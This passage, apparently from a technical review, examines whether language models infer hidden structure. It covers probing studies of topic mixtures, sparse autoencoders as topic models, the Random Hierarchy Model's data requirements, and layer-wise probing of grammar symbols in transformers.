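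For natural text, the researchers fitted LDA to newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles, then trained probes on existing language models to predict LDA's topic mixtures. The table shows how often the largest topic in a probe's prediction matched LDA's. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics (%) | Newsgroups, 100 topics (%) | Wikipedia, 20 topics (%) | Wikipedia, 100 topics (%) |
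|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

Training clearly makes topics easier to read from a model's vectors. The differences between trained models on Wikipedia mean little because the test set had only 60 documents, so each document changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The probes read the average of the vectors at all positions in a document. This average resembles a word count, which may be why the untrained network scored far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 topics.

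In a separate analysis of about 700,000 tokens, GPT-2 predicted the next token slightly better where the probe identified the topic correctly, even after controlling for position and document. This is consistent with the model using topic information, but the researchers did not alter that information to test this.

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, examined where a network encodes topics. They studied a one-layer transformer on text with ten topics of ten words each, with no word shared between topics. They trained it to fill in masked words, so the results apply to next-token prediction only by analogy.

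In one version, only the word embeddings were trained, and attention was fixed to weigh all words equally. For a simplified form of the problem, the paper proves that embeddings of words from the same topic become more similar on average than those of words from different topics. In another version, the embeddings were fixed and the attention layer was trained. The topics appeared first in the value matrix, which determines what each word contributes to the prediction of another, and then in the attention weights. Training only the embeddings, or only the value matrix, gave a loss just slightly higher than training everything, so different parts of a network can encode the same hidden structure with little effect on prediction.

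Li and colleagues found traces of both arrangements in larger models. They fitted a 100-topic LDA model to Wikipedia and compared pairs of words from the same topic with pairs from different topics. The average cosine similarity of the embeddings was 1.2 times as high for same-topic pairs in BERT, and 6.4 times as high in RoBERTa, a later variant. Attention between same-topic words was 1.3 times as strong in BERT and 1.4 times as strong in RoBERTa. In an untrained BERT, the ratios were almost exactly 1.

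Another approach treats a single neuron as a combination of topics. In *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, Lim and Lauw (2023) activated one GPT-2 neuron at a time and calculated how it changed the score of every token in the vocabulary. They took the tokens whose scores rose most and those whose scores fell most, grouped them by how often they occur together in Wikipedia, and searched each group for the most coherent set of ten words.

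One neuron in the smallest GPT-2 produced a set of words about markets ("wholesale", "price", "demand"), another produced a set about colours and shapes, and others produced sets about places and sports. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens that an MLP neuron raised yielded 10.9 topics on average, with a mean coherence of 0.127 on a scale where 0 means that words occur together no more than chance would predict. Random scores put through the same procedure yielded 5.8 topics, with a mean coherence of 0.064. The neurons clearly did better than random scores, but a search for coherent word lists readily finds some even in random scores. These results do not establish whether the model uses a neuron's market words as a unit.

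### Word order

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so LDA gives them the same probability whatever the topics are. It would also make the same prediction after "The barn owl caught a" as after those five words in any other order, and "the" would still be one of its most likely next words. A language model that predicted this way would have a very high loss.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues accept that text is not exchangeable, but argue that topics depend little on word order and that some stretches of text are close to exchangeable, such as the list "apple, banana, cherry". Both points are reasonable, but without exact exchangeability the theorem no longer guarantees that a language model infers topics, so the claim has to rest on the probing results.

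Later work tested language models on data that are exchangeable, such as a prompt containing a series of independent examples. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) checked a property that Bayesian prediction must have in this setting. If a Bayesian observer gives heads a probability of 0.7, the predictions it would make after each possible next result, weighted by how likely that result is, must still average 0.7. When language models continued sequences with their own samples, their predictions had this property over short runs but drifted over longer ones.

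Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, note that transformers often change their next-token probabilities when the same examples appear in a different order. They traced the effect to positional encoding, which marks each token's position. They argue that such failures don't simply refute the Bayesian account, because a model's extra loss relative to a Bayesian predictor measures how far it departs from one. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to predictions that copied the observed frequencies. Approximate inference is therefore still a fair description of some tasks, but the support for it is now this measured similarity rather than de Finetti's theorem.

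A transformer has to be modified to make it insensitive to order. The changes in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) included removing the positional embeddings, altering which tokens can attend to which, and joining each input and its label into one token. A standard transformer has none of these changes, and they would make it worse at modeling ordinary text.

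### A state that changes at every position

LDA gives each document one fixed mixture of topics. A reader's estimate of that mixture changes with each word, but because the mixture is fixed, the estimate settles as the document gets longer. Grammatical state changes with almost every word, however much text came before. In "The barn owl caught a mouse", the topic is the same throughout, but a noun or an adjective is likely after "The", a verb after "owl", and a noun or an adjective again after "a". A language model has to track both hidden variables that persist over long spans, such as topic, and those that keep changing, such as grammatical state.

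*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) extended the argument of *Deep de Finetti* to changing states. The study trained a three-layer transformer on text from hidden Markov models with four states and 64 tokens. A linear probe on the current token's vector identified the most probable state in the ideal observer's posterior for the next state with 90.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 66.6% when the probe used the following token's vector to predict the same posterior, but was 86.5% when it used that vector to predict the posterior updated with the new token. Each vector therefore mainly represented the ideal observer's belief at its own position.

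The same paper tested exchangeable data, for which a good summary doesn't need to contain the individual items. After the model read ten numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown centre and spread, a probe could recover their mean and spread from the model's vector. It recovered the tenth number almost perfectly but the other nine only roughly. As the theory predicts, the vector held a running summary instead of a list of everything the model had seen. Training on prediction can therefore favour a compact summary whether or not the data are exchangeable, and a topic mixture is just one form that summary might take.

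### Averages and sums

Topic weights are never negative and always sum to 1. If the share of illness in a document rises from 30% to 40%, the combined share of the other topics must fall by 10 percentage points. The document's word distribution is a weighted average of the topics' word distributions, so no mixture can make a word more probable than it is in the topic where it is most probable.

Vectors in a network combine differently. In the earlier "caught a" example, "mouse" was likely in wildlife texts, "cold" in illness texts, and "glimpse" moderately likely in both. Suppose that one final vector produces the wildlife probabilities and another the illness probabilities. Adding the vectors adds their scores, and the softmax then multiplies the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. (This leaves out the normalisation step that many models apply before the unembedding.)

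| Next word | Equal mixture of the two topics | Sum of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| cold | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| glimpse | 0.30 | 0.43 |

"Glimpse" goes from the least likely word to the most likely because it alone fits both subjects reasonably well. A network can still learn to produce the mixture when that is the best prediction, but its vectors are not limited to mixtures.

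Directions can also be subtracted, whereas an LDA topic can only add probability. Lim and Lauw found coherent sets among the words that a neuron made less likely. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) describes how adding a positive multiple of a feature's direction to a model's vectors strengthens that feature in the generated text, while a negative multiple weakens it.

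Features can also interact. "Hot dog" means something that neither word means alone, and "not" reverses the effect of "safe". An LDA topic has the same word probabilities whatever other topics are present, but a transformer's MLPs can respond to combinations of features, so the effect of one feature may depend on which others are active.

### Who supplies the tree

Users of flat LDA have to choose the number of topics in advance. Hierarchical LDA is more flexible and infers the tree of topics from the documents. With the same settings, Blei and colleagues obtained different trees for a computing journal, a psychology journal and a general science journal. They also recovered the known trees behind ten simulated datasets with two errors, one of which was a single misplaced path.

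However, hierarchical LDA assumes that there is a tree to find and that each document belongs on one path. A report on avian flu among owls would fit under both wildlife and medicine, but the model can place it under only one. Blei and colleagues suggest allowing several paths per document as an extension. In the journal analyses, they cut the trees off at three levels to make them easier to display. They also chose settings that favoured a broad vocabulary at the top and narrower ones below, so the general-to-specific order came partly from the settings and partly from the data.

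A transformer has no tree of topics in its design, so finding one in its vectors would be evidence about what training on text produces. Hierarchical LDA returns a tree for any collection of documents, so its trees are much weaker evidence that text is organised as a tree.

### Levels of generality and stages of computation

For the layer claim, the most important difference is that a level in a topic tree records how widely a topic's words are used across documents, while a layer in a network is a step in a calculation. Each step can use only what earlier steps have produced, and a word's generality does not determine how many steps a network needs to detect it. For example, "vertex" is a more specialised word than "algorithm", but a network does not necessarily need a different number of layers to recognise it.

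The levels of a topic tree are hard to match to the layers of a language model. The popular account puts word pieces in the first layers and broad meanings in the last. The broadest topic in the tree is the root, which contains words like "the" and "of", so the last layers would correspond to words that a network can recognise from its input embeddings. Inverting the tree would match the last layers to the most specialised topics, which contradicts the popular account. Nothing in the topic model favours either arrangement.

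The algorithm that Blei and colleagues used also fits all levels of the tree together, rather than one at a time. It starts from a provisional assignment and revises it thousands of times. In each round, it picks a path through all the levels for every document, and then a level for every word.

A network could also infer every level in a single layer. Attention would collect evidence from the words so far, and each word could raise the scores of several topics at once. For example, "queue" might raise the scores for computer science, networking and the study of waiting times. The one-layer transformer that Li and colleagues studied learned a flat set of topics this way, and adding broader topics to the set would not by itself require another layer.

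The available evidence also doesn't suggest that topics are encoded only in the last layers. When Zhang, McCoy and colleagues compared the layers of pretrained models, they found topic mixtures "encoded equally well by later layers and earlier layers". They compared only flat topics, so their result does not rule out an order across layers for broad and narrow topics. Explaining such an order, if it exists, would require a theory of how networks compute, which topic models do not provide.

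### What survives

A modest version of the comparison is true. Keeping track of a document's theme improves prediction, and a linear probe can read information about themes from trained models. This version doesn't depend on de Finetti's theorem. The result in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, for example, does not require words to be exchangeable.

Researchers have also applied topic models to language models. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) treats a language model's next-token probabilities for theme-related words as an implicit prediction about topics, and trains a separate topic model to match them. The topics and mixtures are explicit only in the topic model.

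Zheng and colleagues apply LDA to sparse autoencoder features instead of words. They count how often each feature is strongly active in a document, remove features that look irrelevant to topics, such as grammatical ones, and fit LDA to the counts. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, ordinary LDA found religion and some broad poetic themes, while the new version found religion, history and race. The new topics describe documents better, but they don't show that the language model organises its features into those topics, because LDA groups the features afterwards.

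Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, propose a closer mathematical link. They describe the embedding of a whole document as a sum of many small contributions, each pointing along a topic's direction, plus noise. Unlike LDA, their model gives each contribution a strength, because mixtures with weights that sum to 1 could not reach every point in the vector space. Under certain assumptions, finding the most probable explanation of an embedding D means minimising

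‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β‖a‖₁.

The columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the noise variance, and a is the topic mixture multiplied by its total strength. The number β sets the penalty on that strength. Up to scaling, this is the sparse autoencoder loss from the first section, with non-negative features corresponding to topics.

The resulting topics also scored well on the usual measures. Girrbach and Akata gave a language model five words from a topic and one that didn't belong, and asked it to find the intruder. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54.3% of the time on average across five text collections, compared with 44.6% for topics from the best rival method. They conclude that features are better understood as themes than as controls for steering a model. However, their argument concerns embeddings of whole documents, whereas most sparse autoencoders used to study language models work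 on the vector at each token.

Their derivation assumes that the strengths of different topics are independent once the document's mixture is known. This rules out the structure that a category hierarchy needs, because "owl" and "bird" features would not be independent. Girrbach and Akata suggest that autoencoders with nested features could lead to hierarchical topic models, but leave the derivation to future work. Zhang, Li and Griffiths also leave hierarchical models to future work.

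## How a tree of hidden variables can be learned from token statistics

Grammars can describe how small pieces of text combine into larger ones, which topic models cannot do because they ignore word order. In a grammar, a tree of hidden symbols generates each sentence, and a symbol such as "noun phrase" stands above the pieces that make it up. The tree is therefore a hierarchy of parts and wholes, not of categories. Theorists have used artificial grammars to calculate how much text a learner needs to recover the tree from the tokens alone.

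### Grammars and the Random Hierarchy Model

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) consists of visible symbols (the tokens), hidden symbols, a start symbol, and rules that replace one hidden symbol with a string of other symbols. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol sum to 1. A very small grammar of English might have these rules:

- sentence → noun phrase + "caught" + noun phrase (probability 1)
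- noun phrase → "the" + noun (0.6), or "a" + noun (0.4)
- noun → "owl" (0.5), or "mouse" (0.5)

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produced it. For "the owl caught a mouse", that is 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. "Context-free" means the choice of rule for a symbol does not depend on anything around it, so "a mouse caught the owl" is just as probable.

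General PCFGs are hard to analyse mathematically. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced a simpler kind, the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), which has four settings:

- The tree has L levels of hidden symbols above the tokens.
- Every level, including the tokens, has its own vocabulary of v symbols.
- Every hidden symbol has m rules, all equally probable.
- Every rule replaces a symbol with s symbols from the level below, so each string has s^L tokens.

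The rules are chosen at random when the grammar is created and then stay fixed. No two symbols can share an expansion, so a group of s sibling symbols, called a tuple, always identifies its parent.

The smallest interesting case, with v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2, fits in a table. The tokens are a, b and c, the level-1 symbols are A, B and C, and the level-2 symbols are X, Y and Z.

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
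|---|---|
| X | AB or CA |
| Y | BB or AC |
| Z | BA or CC |
| A | ab or cc |
| B | ba or ac |
| C | bb or ca |

To generate a string, we draw a top symbol at random, say Y, and one of its two rules, say AC. We then expand A into "ab" and C into "ca", which gives "abca". This string has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. The grammar generates 24 of the 81 possible four-token strings, all equally often.

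### Grouping tuples by what they predict

Someone who saw only the strings could still discover the level-1 symbols, by counting how often each token comes last after each opening pair.

| Opening pair | Last token a | Last token b | Last token c | Hidden parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A |
| cc | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | B |
| ac | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | B |
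| bb | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | C |
| ca | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | C |

The six pairs fall into three groups with identical probabilities, one group for each hidden parent. "ab" and "cc" have the same parent, A, but no token in common, while "ab" and "bb" end in the same token but have different parents. The probabilities for "ab" and "cc" match because, once the first hidden symbol is A, the rest of the string is independent of which pair A expands into. Researchers call tuples with the same parent synonyms.

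Finding the groups also improves prediction. After "abc", a predictor that uses only the "c" gives "a" and "c" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. But the opening "ab" shows that the first hidden symbol is A, so the second must be B or C. Of these, only C has an expansion that starts with "c", so the last token must be "a". A predictor that also uses the "ab" can therefore reduce the loss to zero.

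The learner can then replace each pair with the name of its group, turning "abca" into "AC", and treat the groups as new tokens. In a taller tree, it would next group pairs such as AB and CA by what they predict, and continue upwards. It cannot recover the top level this way. The six level-1 pairs in the example are equally common and have no surrounding tokens, so the strings contain no evidence that AB and CA share the parent X.

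Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) argued in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* that networks trained to predict tokens learn in this way. The alternative, counting what follows each complete context, quickly becomes impossible. If v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the level-4 symbols can generate about 10¹⁵ different 16-token strings. Predicting from the hidden symbols requires far fewer variables. In a tree with ten levels and 1,024 tokens, the last token depends on only 11 variables: the token next to it, one hidden symbol for each of nine levels, and the root.

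### What each level costs

With unlimited text, synonyms would have exactly the same correlations. In a limited sample, chance differences in the counts hide the pattern. The correlation between a tuple μ and a token ν elsewhere in the string is

C(μ, ν) = p(μ and ν) − p(μ) p(ν).

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, calculate when a learner can detect it. Across randomly drawn grammars, the true correlation has a variance of about (1 − f) / (v³ m^(d+1)). Here d is the number of steps through the tree from the tuple's parent to the token, and f = m / v^(s−1) is the share of possible tuples that the grammar allows. Estimating the correlation from P strings adds noise with a variance of about 1 / (v² m P). The signal is larger than the noise when

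P > v · m^d / (1 − f).

Each step through the tree multiplies the cost by m, because it passes through a rule that could have produced m different results.

To find the level-1 symbols, the learner compares tuples of tokens with a token in a neighbouring tuple. The path from the first tuple's level-1 parent to that token goes up one step to level 2 and down two, so d = 3. To find the level-2 symbols, the learner compares tuples of level-1 symbols with a token. This path goes up one step to level 3 and down three, so d = 4. In general d = ℓ + 2, and learning the symbols at level ℓ takes about v·m^(ℓ+2) strings.

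For v = 32 and m = 8, that is about 16,000 strings for level 1, 131,000 for level 2 and 1.05 million for level 3. These figures omit the factor 1/(1 − f), which adds a third when s = 2. As its training data grows, a learner therefore discovers the low levels first. This order runs from short spans to long ones, which is a separate matter from whether models learn broad categories before narrow ones.

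The number of strings needed grows exponentially with depth, but so does the length of text that a symbol covers. With s = 2, going up one level doubles the length and multiplies the number of strings by eight, so the number of strings grows as the cube of the length. Level 4 would take about 8.4 million strings, far fewer than counting whole contexts would require, since there are 10¹⁵ possible contexts.

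Cagnetta and Wyart tested their theory on three-layer transformers, using grammars with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and three hidden levels. The models predicted the eighth token from the previous seven. On average, about 8.7 of the 32 tokens are possible given only the previous token, about 3.1 given the last three, and about 1.7 given all seven. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps that roughly matched these numbers. Models with a shorter context window stopped improving at the step their window allowed.

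In the 2025 study, the researchers also tested whether transformers treat synonyms alike. When they replaced part of a string with a synonym, the final vectors of a well-trained transformer hardly changed. The vectors changed much more when the researchers replaced the hidden symbol itself, along with everything below it. The transformers had evidently learned to ignore the differences between synonyms, which they would not have needed to do to count whole contexts.

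With many levels, the steps merge into a power law, the kind of smooth improvement with data that developers see in real language models. Real words also have very unequal frequencies, which could produce a power law without any hierarchy. To separate the two effects, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart gave the rules at one level of the grammar similarly unequal probabilities in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025). For next-token prediction, this changed the details of the learning curve but not its overall rate, which depended on the hierarchy.

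### Transformers and convolutional networks

The formula v·m^(ℓ+2) assumes a learner can apply a rule everywhere once it has discovered it in one place. Convolutional networks do this automatically because they apply the same small filter at every position. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues found that convolutional networks improved at the rate this formula predicts, while transformers improved more slowly, at a rate matching v·m^(2ℓ+1). For v = 32 and m = 8, the two formulas give the same number of strings for level 1, but the second gives about 1.05 million for level 2 and 67 million for level 3.

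The steeper formula describes a learner that must discover the level-1 groups separately in distant parts of the string, by correlating raw tokens there with the last token. The researchers tested this explanation with a network that had local filters but different weights at each position. It matched the convolutional network for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate.

This may overstate how much data ordinary language models need. The transformers had no MLPs, and they predicted only the last token of each string, whereas language models learn from predictions at every position. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) later trained transformers to fill in randomly chosen tokens throughout the string. The amount of data these transformers needed grew in line with the formula that requires less data. Predicting at many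 positions might explain the difference, but neither study tested standard next-token training.

The convolutional networks also had the shape of the tree built into their design, because their filters covered exactly s tokens without overlapping. This advantage would not carry over to real text.

### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

Higher levels are harder to learn because the learner compares larger units with single tokens that are further away in the tree. Korchinski and colleagues show that this added difficulty disappears if the learner predicts its own hidden symbols instead of tokens. Once it has found the level-1 symbols, it can compare tuples of them with a neighbouring level-1 symbol. The path between them is three steps long, as it was for tokens, and the same is true at every level above.

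They prove that a simple procedure can recover every level below the top from about v·m³ strings, apart from a logarithmic factor. At each level, the procedure does the following:

1. Divide the current symbols into tuples.
2. For each tuple, count how often each symbol occurs at a fixed place in a neighbouring tuple.
3. Sort the tuples into v groups with similar counts.
4. Use the groups as the symbols of the next level.

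For v = 32 and m = 8, learning the whole tree below the top takes about 16,000 strings, regardless of its height. With five hidden levels, token prediction would take about 8.4 million. The proof assumes that all permitted tuples are about equally common and that different parents predict clearly different neighbours. The procedure also needs s in advance to divide up the string.

A general-purpose training method showed the same pattern without these instructions. In data2vec, a "student" network receives a text with some tokens hidden and has to predict the internal vectors of a "teacher" network, which receives the whole text. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so what the student learns becomes part of what it has to predict next. On grammars with four hidden levels, Korchinski and colleagues found that the amount of data this method needed grew as m^2.8,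 close to the predicted m^3. For a transformer of the same size that predicted hidden tokens, the growth was close to the predicted m^5.

These results describe how fast the amount of data needed grows as m increases. They do not show how much data the method would save on real text, where nobody knows the values of m and L or whether they exist. As a next step, Korchinski and colleagues propose comparing data2vec with next-token prediction at different amounts of data. They also suggest that predicting hidden symbols might help explain why children learn language from far less text than models do, though they acknowledge other explanations, such as children's experience of the physical world.

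### Adding a concept target to a language model

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on natural text in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. Their model, ConceptLM, predicts both the next token and the next "concept", their term for the average of the model's internal vectors over a block of four tokens. It predicts the next block's concept as a weighted combination of entries from a learned codebook, then uses this prediction to help choose the individual tokens.

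In models based on GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM matched the largest standard model while using 76% of the training tokens, or 63% of the parameters. The researchers also continued training an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 9.6 billion tokens. With the concept target, its average score on four benchmarks was 0.4 points higher than with token prediction alone.

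Much of ConceptLM's gain over the standard model may come from the added components that process text in larger units, rather than from its explicit concept target. ContextLM, an earlier model, also processes text in larger units but has no such target. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard model averaged 43.9% on nine tasks, ContextLM 45.0% and ConceptLM 45.1%.

ConceptLM's concepts are also very different from "owl" or "bird". Each covers four tokens, even if that cuts a phrase in half, and there is only one level of concepts above the tokens. The results suggest that token prediction leaves some room for improvement, as the theory predicts, but the savings are modest and do not show that a hierarchy produced them.

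### Phrases of varying length

Real phrases vary in length, so a learner also has to work out where each one begins and ends. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies a version of the RHM in which a symbol can expand into two or three others. The same three tokens may then be one unit, or a two-token unit followed by the start of another. Similarly, a reader of "the complex houses students" may first take "the complex houses" for a noun phrase, although "houses" is the verb.

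A learner can resolve the ambiguity by combining statistics from many sentences. Tokens that form a unit correlate consistently with the rest of the structure, while accidental neighbours add mostly noise. Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses this difference to infer the rules level by level. The amount of data it needs grows only as a power of the typical sentence length. Convolutional networks and transformers both needed about as much data as the theory predicted.

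However, these networks were trained on labeled data to predict the top symbol of each sentence from its tokens. Next-token prediction provides no such label, so the result shows that varying tree shapes are not a fundamental obstacle, but it doesn't show how much harder they make learning for a language model.

### What theorists have proved about training

The formulas for how much data neural networks need assume that gradient descent will find any correlation strong enough to detect, which Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge they have not proved. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) give a proof for a different task, predicting the top symbol of a string, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They prove that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer at a time with gradient descent, can learn this task from roughly m^L labelled strings.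 Researchers had earlier conjectured that a shallow network needs about m to the power s^L. For m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, these numbers are 512 and about 17 million, ignoring constant factors.

Their proof uses three conditions, which they suggest may be enough for step-by-step learning more generally. The target must be correlated with its low-level parts, so that the first layer can start learning before the others have learned anything. The training signal must be clean enough that a low layer does not start fitting patterns that belong to higher layers. And fitting the signal must produce features that the next layer can use. They also give the network s in advance and train its layers in sequence, whereas developers train all the layers of a language model together.

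### When the tree can be recovered at all

Some trees cannot be detected from the text they produce. If the small grammar above had three rules per symbol instead of two, it would allow all nine pairs at both levels. All 81 strings would then be equally probable, and no amount of data would reveal that a tree had produced them. A milder problem is that a learner would merge two hidden symbols if they predicted exactly the same things about the rest of the string.

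*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives general conditions for recovering a hierarchy of hidden variables. Its examples are step-by-step solutions to problems, in which the hidden variables are choices such as which operation to apply next. One condition is that different choices leave different evidence in the text. For example, someone solving 2(x + 3) = 14 may next write x + 3 = 7 or 2x + 6 = 14, which shows whether they divided by 2 or expanded the brackets. Another condition is that each context allows only a few sensible choices. Under these and other conditions, the distribution of solutions determines the hidden variables and the links between them, but not their names.

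Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token statistics. Kong and colleagues rule out most of these alternatives by assuming from the start that a certain kind of hierarchy produced the text, so their theorem is no evidence that language has such a hierarchy. The theorem is also about what can be worked out from the full distribution, which training data may not cover. If the training solutions always show two steps together, a model can imitate them without learning that the steps are separate. Kong and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but text used for next-token prediction could also leave out examples of the steps apart.

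### Is language such a tree?

Unlike natural language, the RHM has equally probable rules, trees that all have the same shape, and perfectly interchangeable synonyms. Its phrases also can't contain other phrases of the same kind, as "the owl in the barn" contains "the barn". Cagnetta and Wyart add that context-free rules cover most but not all of the sentence structures in natural languages.

They did test one broader prediction on real text, using Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters weakened with distance t roughly as t^−1.4. Sampling noise shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so the number needed to detect correlations at distance t should grow roughly as t^2.8. Doubling the distance therefore takes about seven times as much data. Small transformers with limited context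 windows stopped improving at training-set sizes that grew with window length at this rate. The result supports the idea that more data lets models learn longer-range structure, but it isn't specific evidence for trees, because the argument requires only that correlations weaken with distance.

A network may not learn a tree even when one would explain the data. Cagnetta and Wyart point to earlier experiments with text that fitted both a context-free grammar and a simpler rule without a hierarchy. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the grammar instead of the simpler rule.

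A more direct approach is to build a tree-shaped model and see how well it predicts real text. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) does this with models called tree-grams. At each level, a tree-gram merges some neighbouring vectors in pairs and passes the others up singly, which roughly halves the number of vectors. Unlike in a PCFG, training determines what the hidden nodes represent. The researchers can set the window length, n, and the vector size separately.

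The researchers trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. They compared the results with the n-gram entropy, which is the lowest possible loss for each window length. They estimated this entropy using the loss of large neural language models, because several kinds of model converged on nearly the same value.

Tree-grams matched the estimate for windows of up to about eight tokens, including the predicted one, and did far better than traditional count-based models. They also beat shallow transformers with the same number of parameters. Deep transformers did better on longer windows. The gap shrank when tree-grams used larger vectors, and Das and colleagues say it may only reflect poor training methods for this new kind of model. The gap is therefore weak evidence that longer text lacks a tree structure. The success on short windows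 is not strong evidence for a tree either, because tree-grams also contain MLPs, which can learn many patterns that a simple grammar cannot express.

In one experiment, the model could choose between many tree shapes at each level. It relied on so few that the researchers could remove up to 95% of the shapes with little effect on its predictions. This may be because a few shapes fit most short stretches of a simple story, or because the exact shape matters little to a model this flexible. A model that followed the grammar of each sentence would probably need more variety, since phrase boundaries fall in different places from sentence to sentence.

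## Whether deeper layers represent higher levels of the tree

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a learner discovers the low levels of a tree before the high ones as its training data grows. Where a trained network represents each level is a separate question. One reason to expect one level per layer is that a level-2 symbol depends on the level-1 symbols below it, so a network that works those out first can combine them only at a later step. But attention could also gather four tokens at once and a wide MLP could recognise the level-2 symbol directly, or the network could spread the work for one level over several layers. Researchers can test this with artificial grammars, because they know the tree behind every string.

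### Grammar symbols inside a trained model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models to predict the next token in strings from artificial grammars, without giving them the strings' trees. The main grammars had five hidden levels between the root and the tokens, with three symbols at each level. Every symbol expanded into two or three others, so strings were typically 200 to 300 tokens long. The strings were ambiguous because the same few tokens could come from different symbols.

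The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the hidden symbols above each token from the last layer's vectors. The probe could combine vectors from several positions, but the weight of each position did not depend on the tokens, which limited how much parsing the probe could do itself. The table shows its accuracy on the hardest grammar. Level 1 is just above the tokens, and level 5 is just below the root.

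| Hidden level | GPT-2 with relative positions (%) | GPT-2 with fixed attention (%) | DeBERTa (%) | Untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa learns by filling in masked tokens, and its vectors contain less information about the levels near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the 20 or so tokens around a gap are usually enough to fill it, so knowing the high levels helps little. If so, the training task affects how much of the tree a model represents, as we would expect if the inference claim is right.

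The models that predict the next token encode information about a symbol at the end of the text it covers. A probe could identify the symbol from only the vector at that position, or at its immediate neighbours. This makes sense for a model that processes text from left to right, since it often cannot identify a phrase until the phrase is complete.

Attention also followed the tree. After the researchers subtracted the general tendency to attend to nearby tokens, the last token of a phrase attended most to the last tokens of adjacent phrases. They compare this to dynamic programming, the standard way to parse such grammars. The parser records which symbols could have produced each stretch of text, and it builds the results for longer stretches by joining two neighbouring shorter ones. To do the same, a transformer would have to fetch the result for the earlier stretch from the position where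 that stretch ended.

The fixed-attention model complicates this explanation. Each of its heads averages over a set number of previous tokens, from 1 to 255, so it cannot attend selectively to the ends of phrases. The model's predictions were less accurate than those of the model with relative positions, but the probe recovered the hidden symbols equally well from both. The standard models may infer the tree through attention between phrase endings, but a network can represent the tree without such attention.

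Allen-Zhu and Li also probed all 12 layers and found that the symbols nearest the root became readable only in the deeper ones. This directly supports the claim that deeper layers represent higher levels of the tree, at least for a part-whole hierarchy. However, the probes show only what the vectors encode. Allen-Zhu and Li did not remove the symbols from the vectors to see whether predictions got worse.

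### Belief propagation and attention maps

A second way to look for levels is to compare a network with belief propagation, an algorithm that climbs the tree one level at a time. It calculates the probability of every hidden symbol, and of any missing token, by passing messages along the branches. Messages going up to a symbol carry evidence from the tokens below it, while messages going down carry evidence from the rest of the tree. The algorithm multiplies the two to get the symbol's probability.

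In the small grammar from the previous section, for example, the token after "abc" has to be "a". Belief propagation finds this by combining two messages about the parent of the last pair. The message up from "c" is "A or C" and the message down from the opening "ab" is "B or C", so the parent must be C.

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers to fill in one masked token in 16-token strings generated by a tree with four levels of branching. The transformers' predicted probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation. The match was looser but still clear on strings of random tokens, which are very different from the training data.

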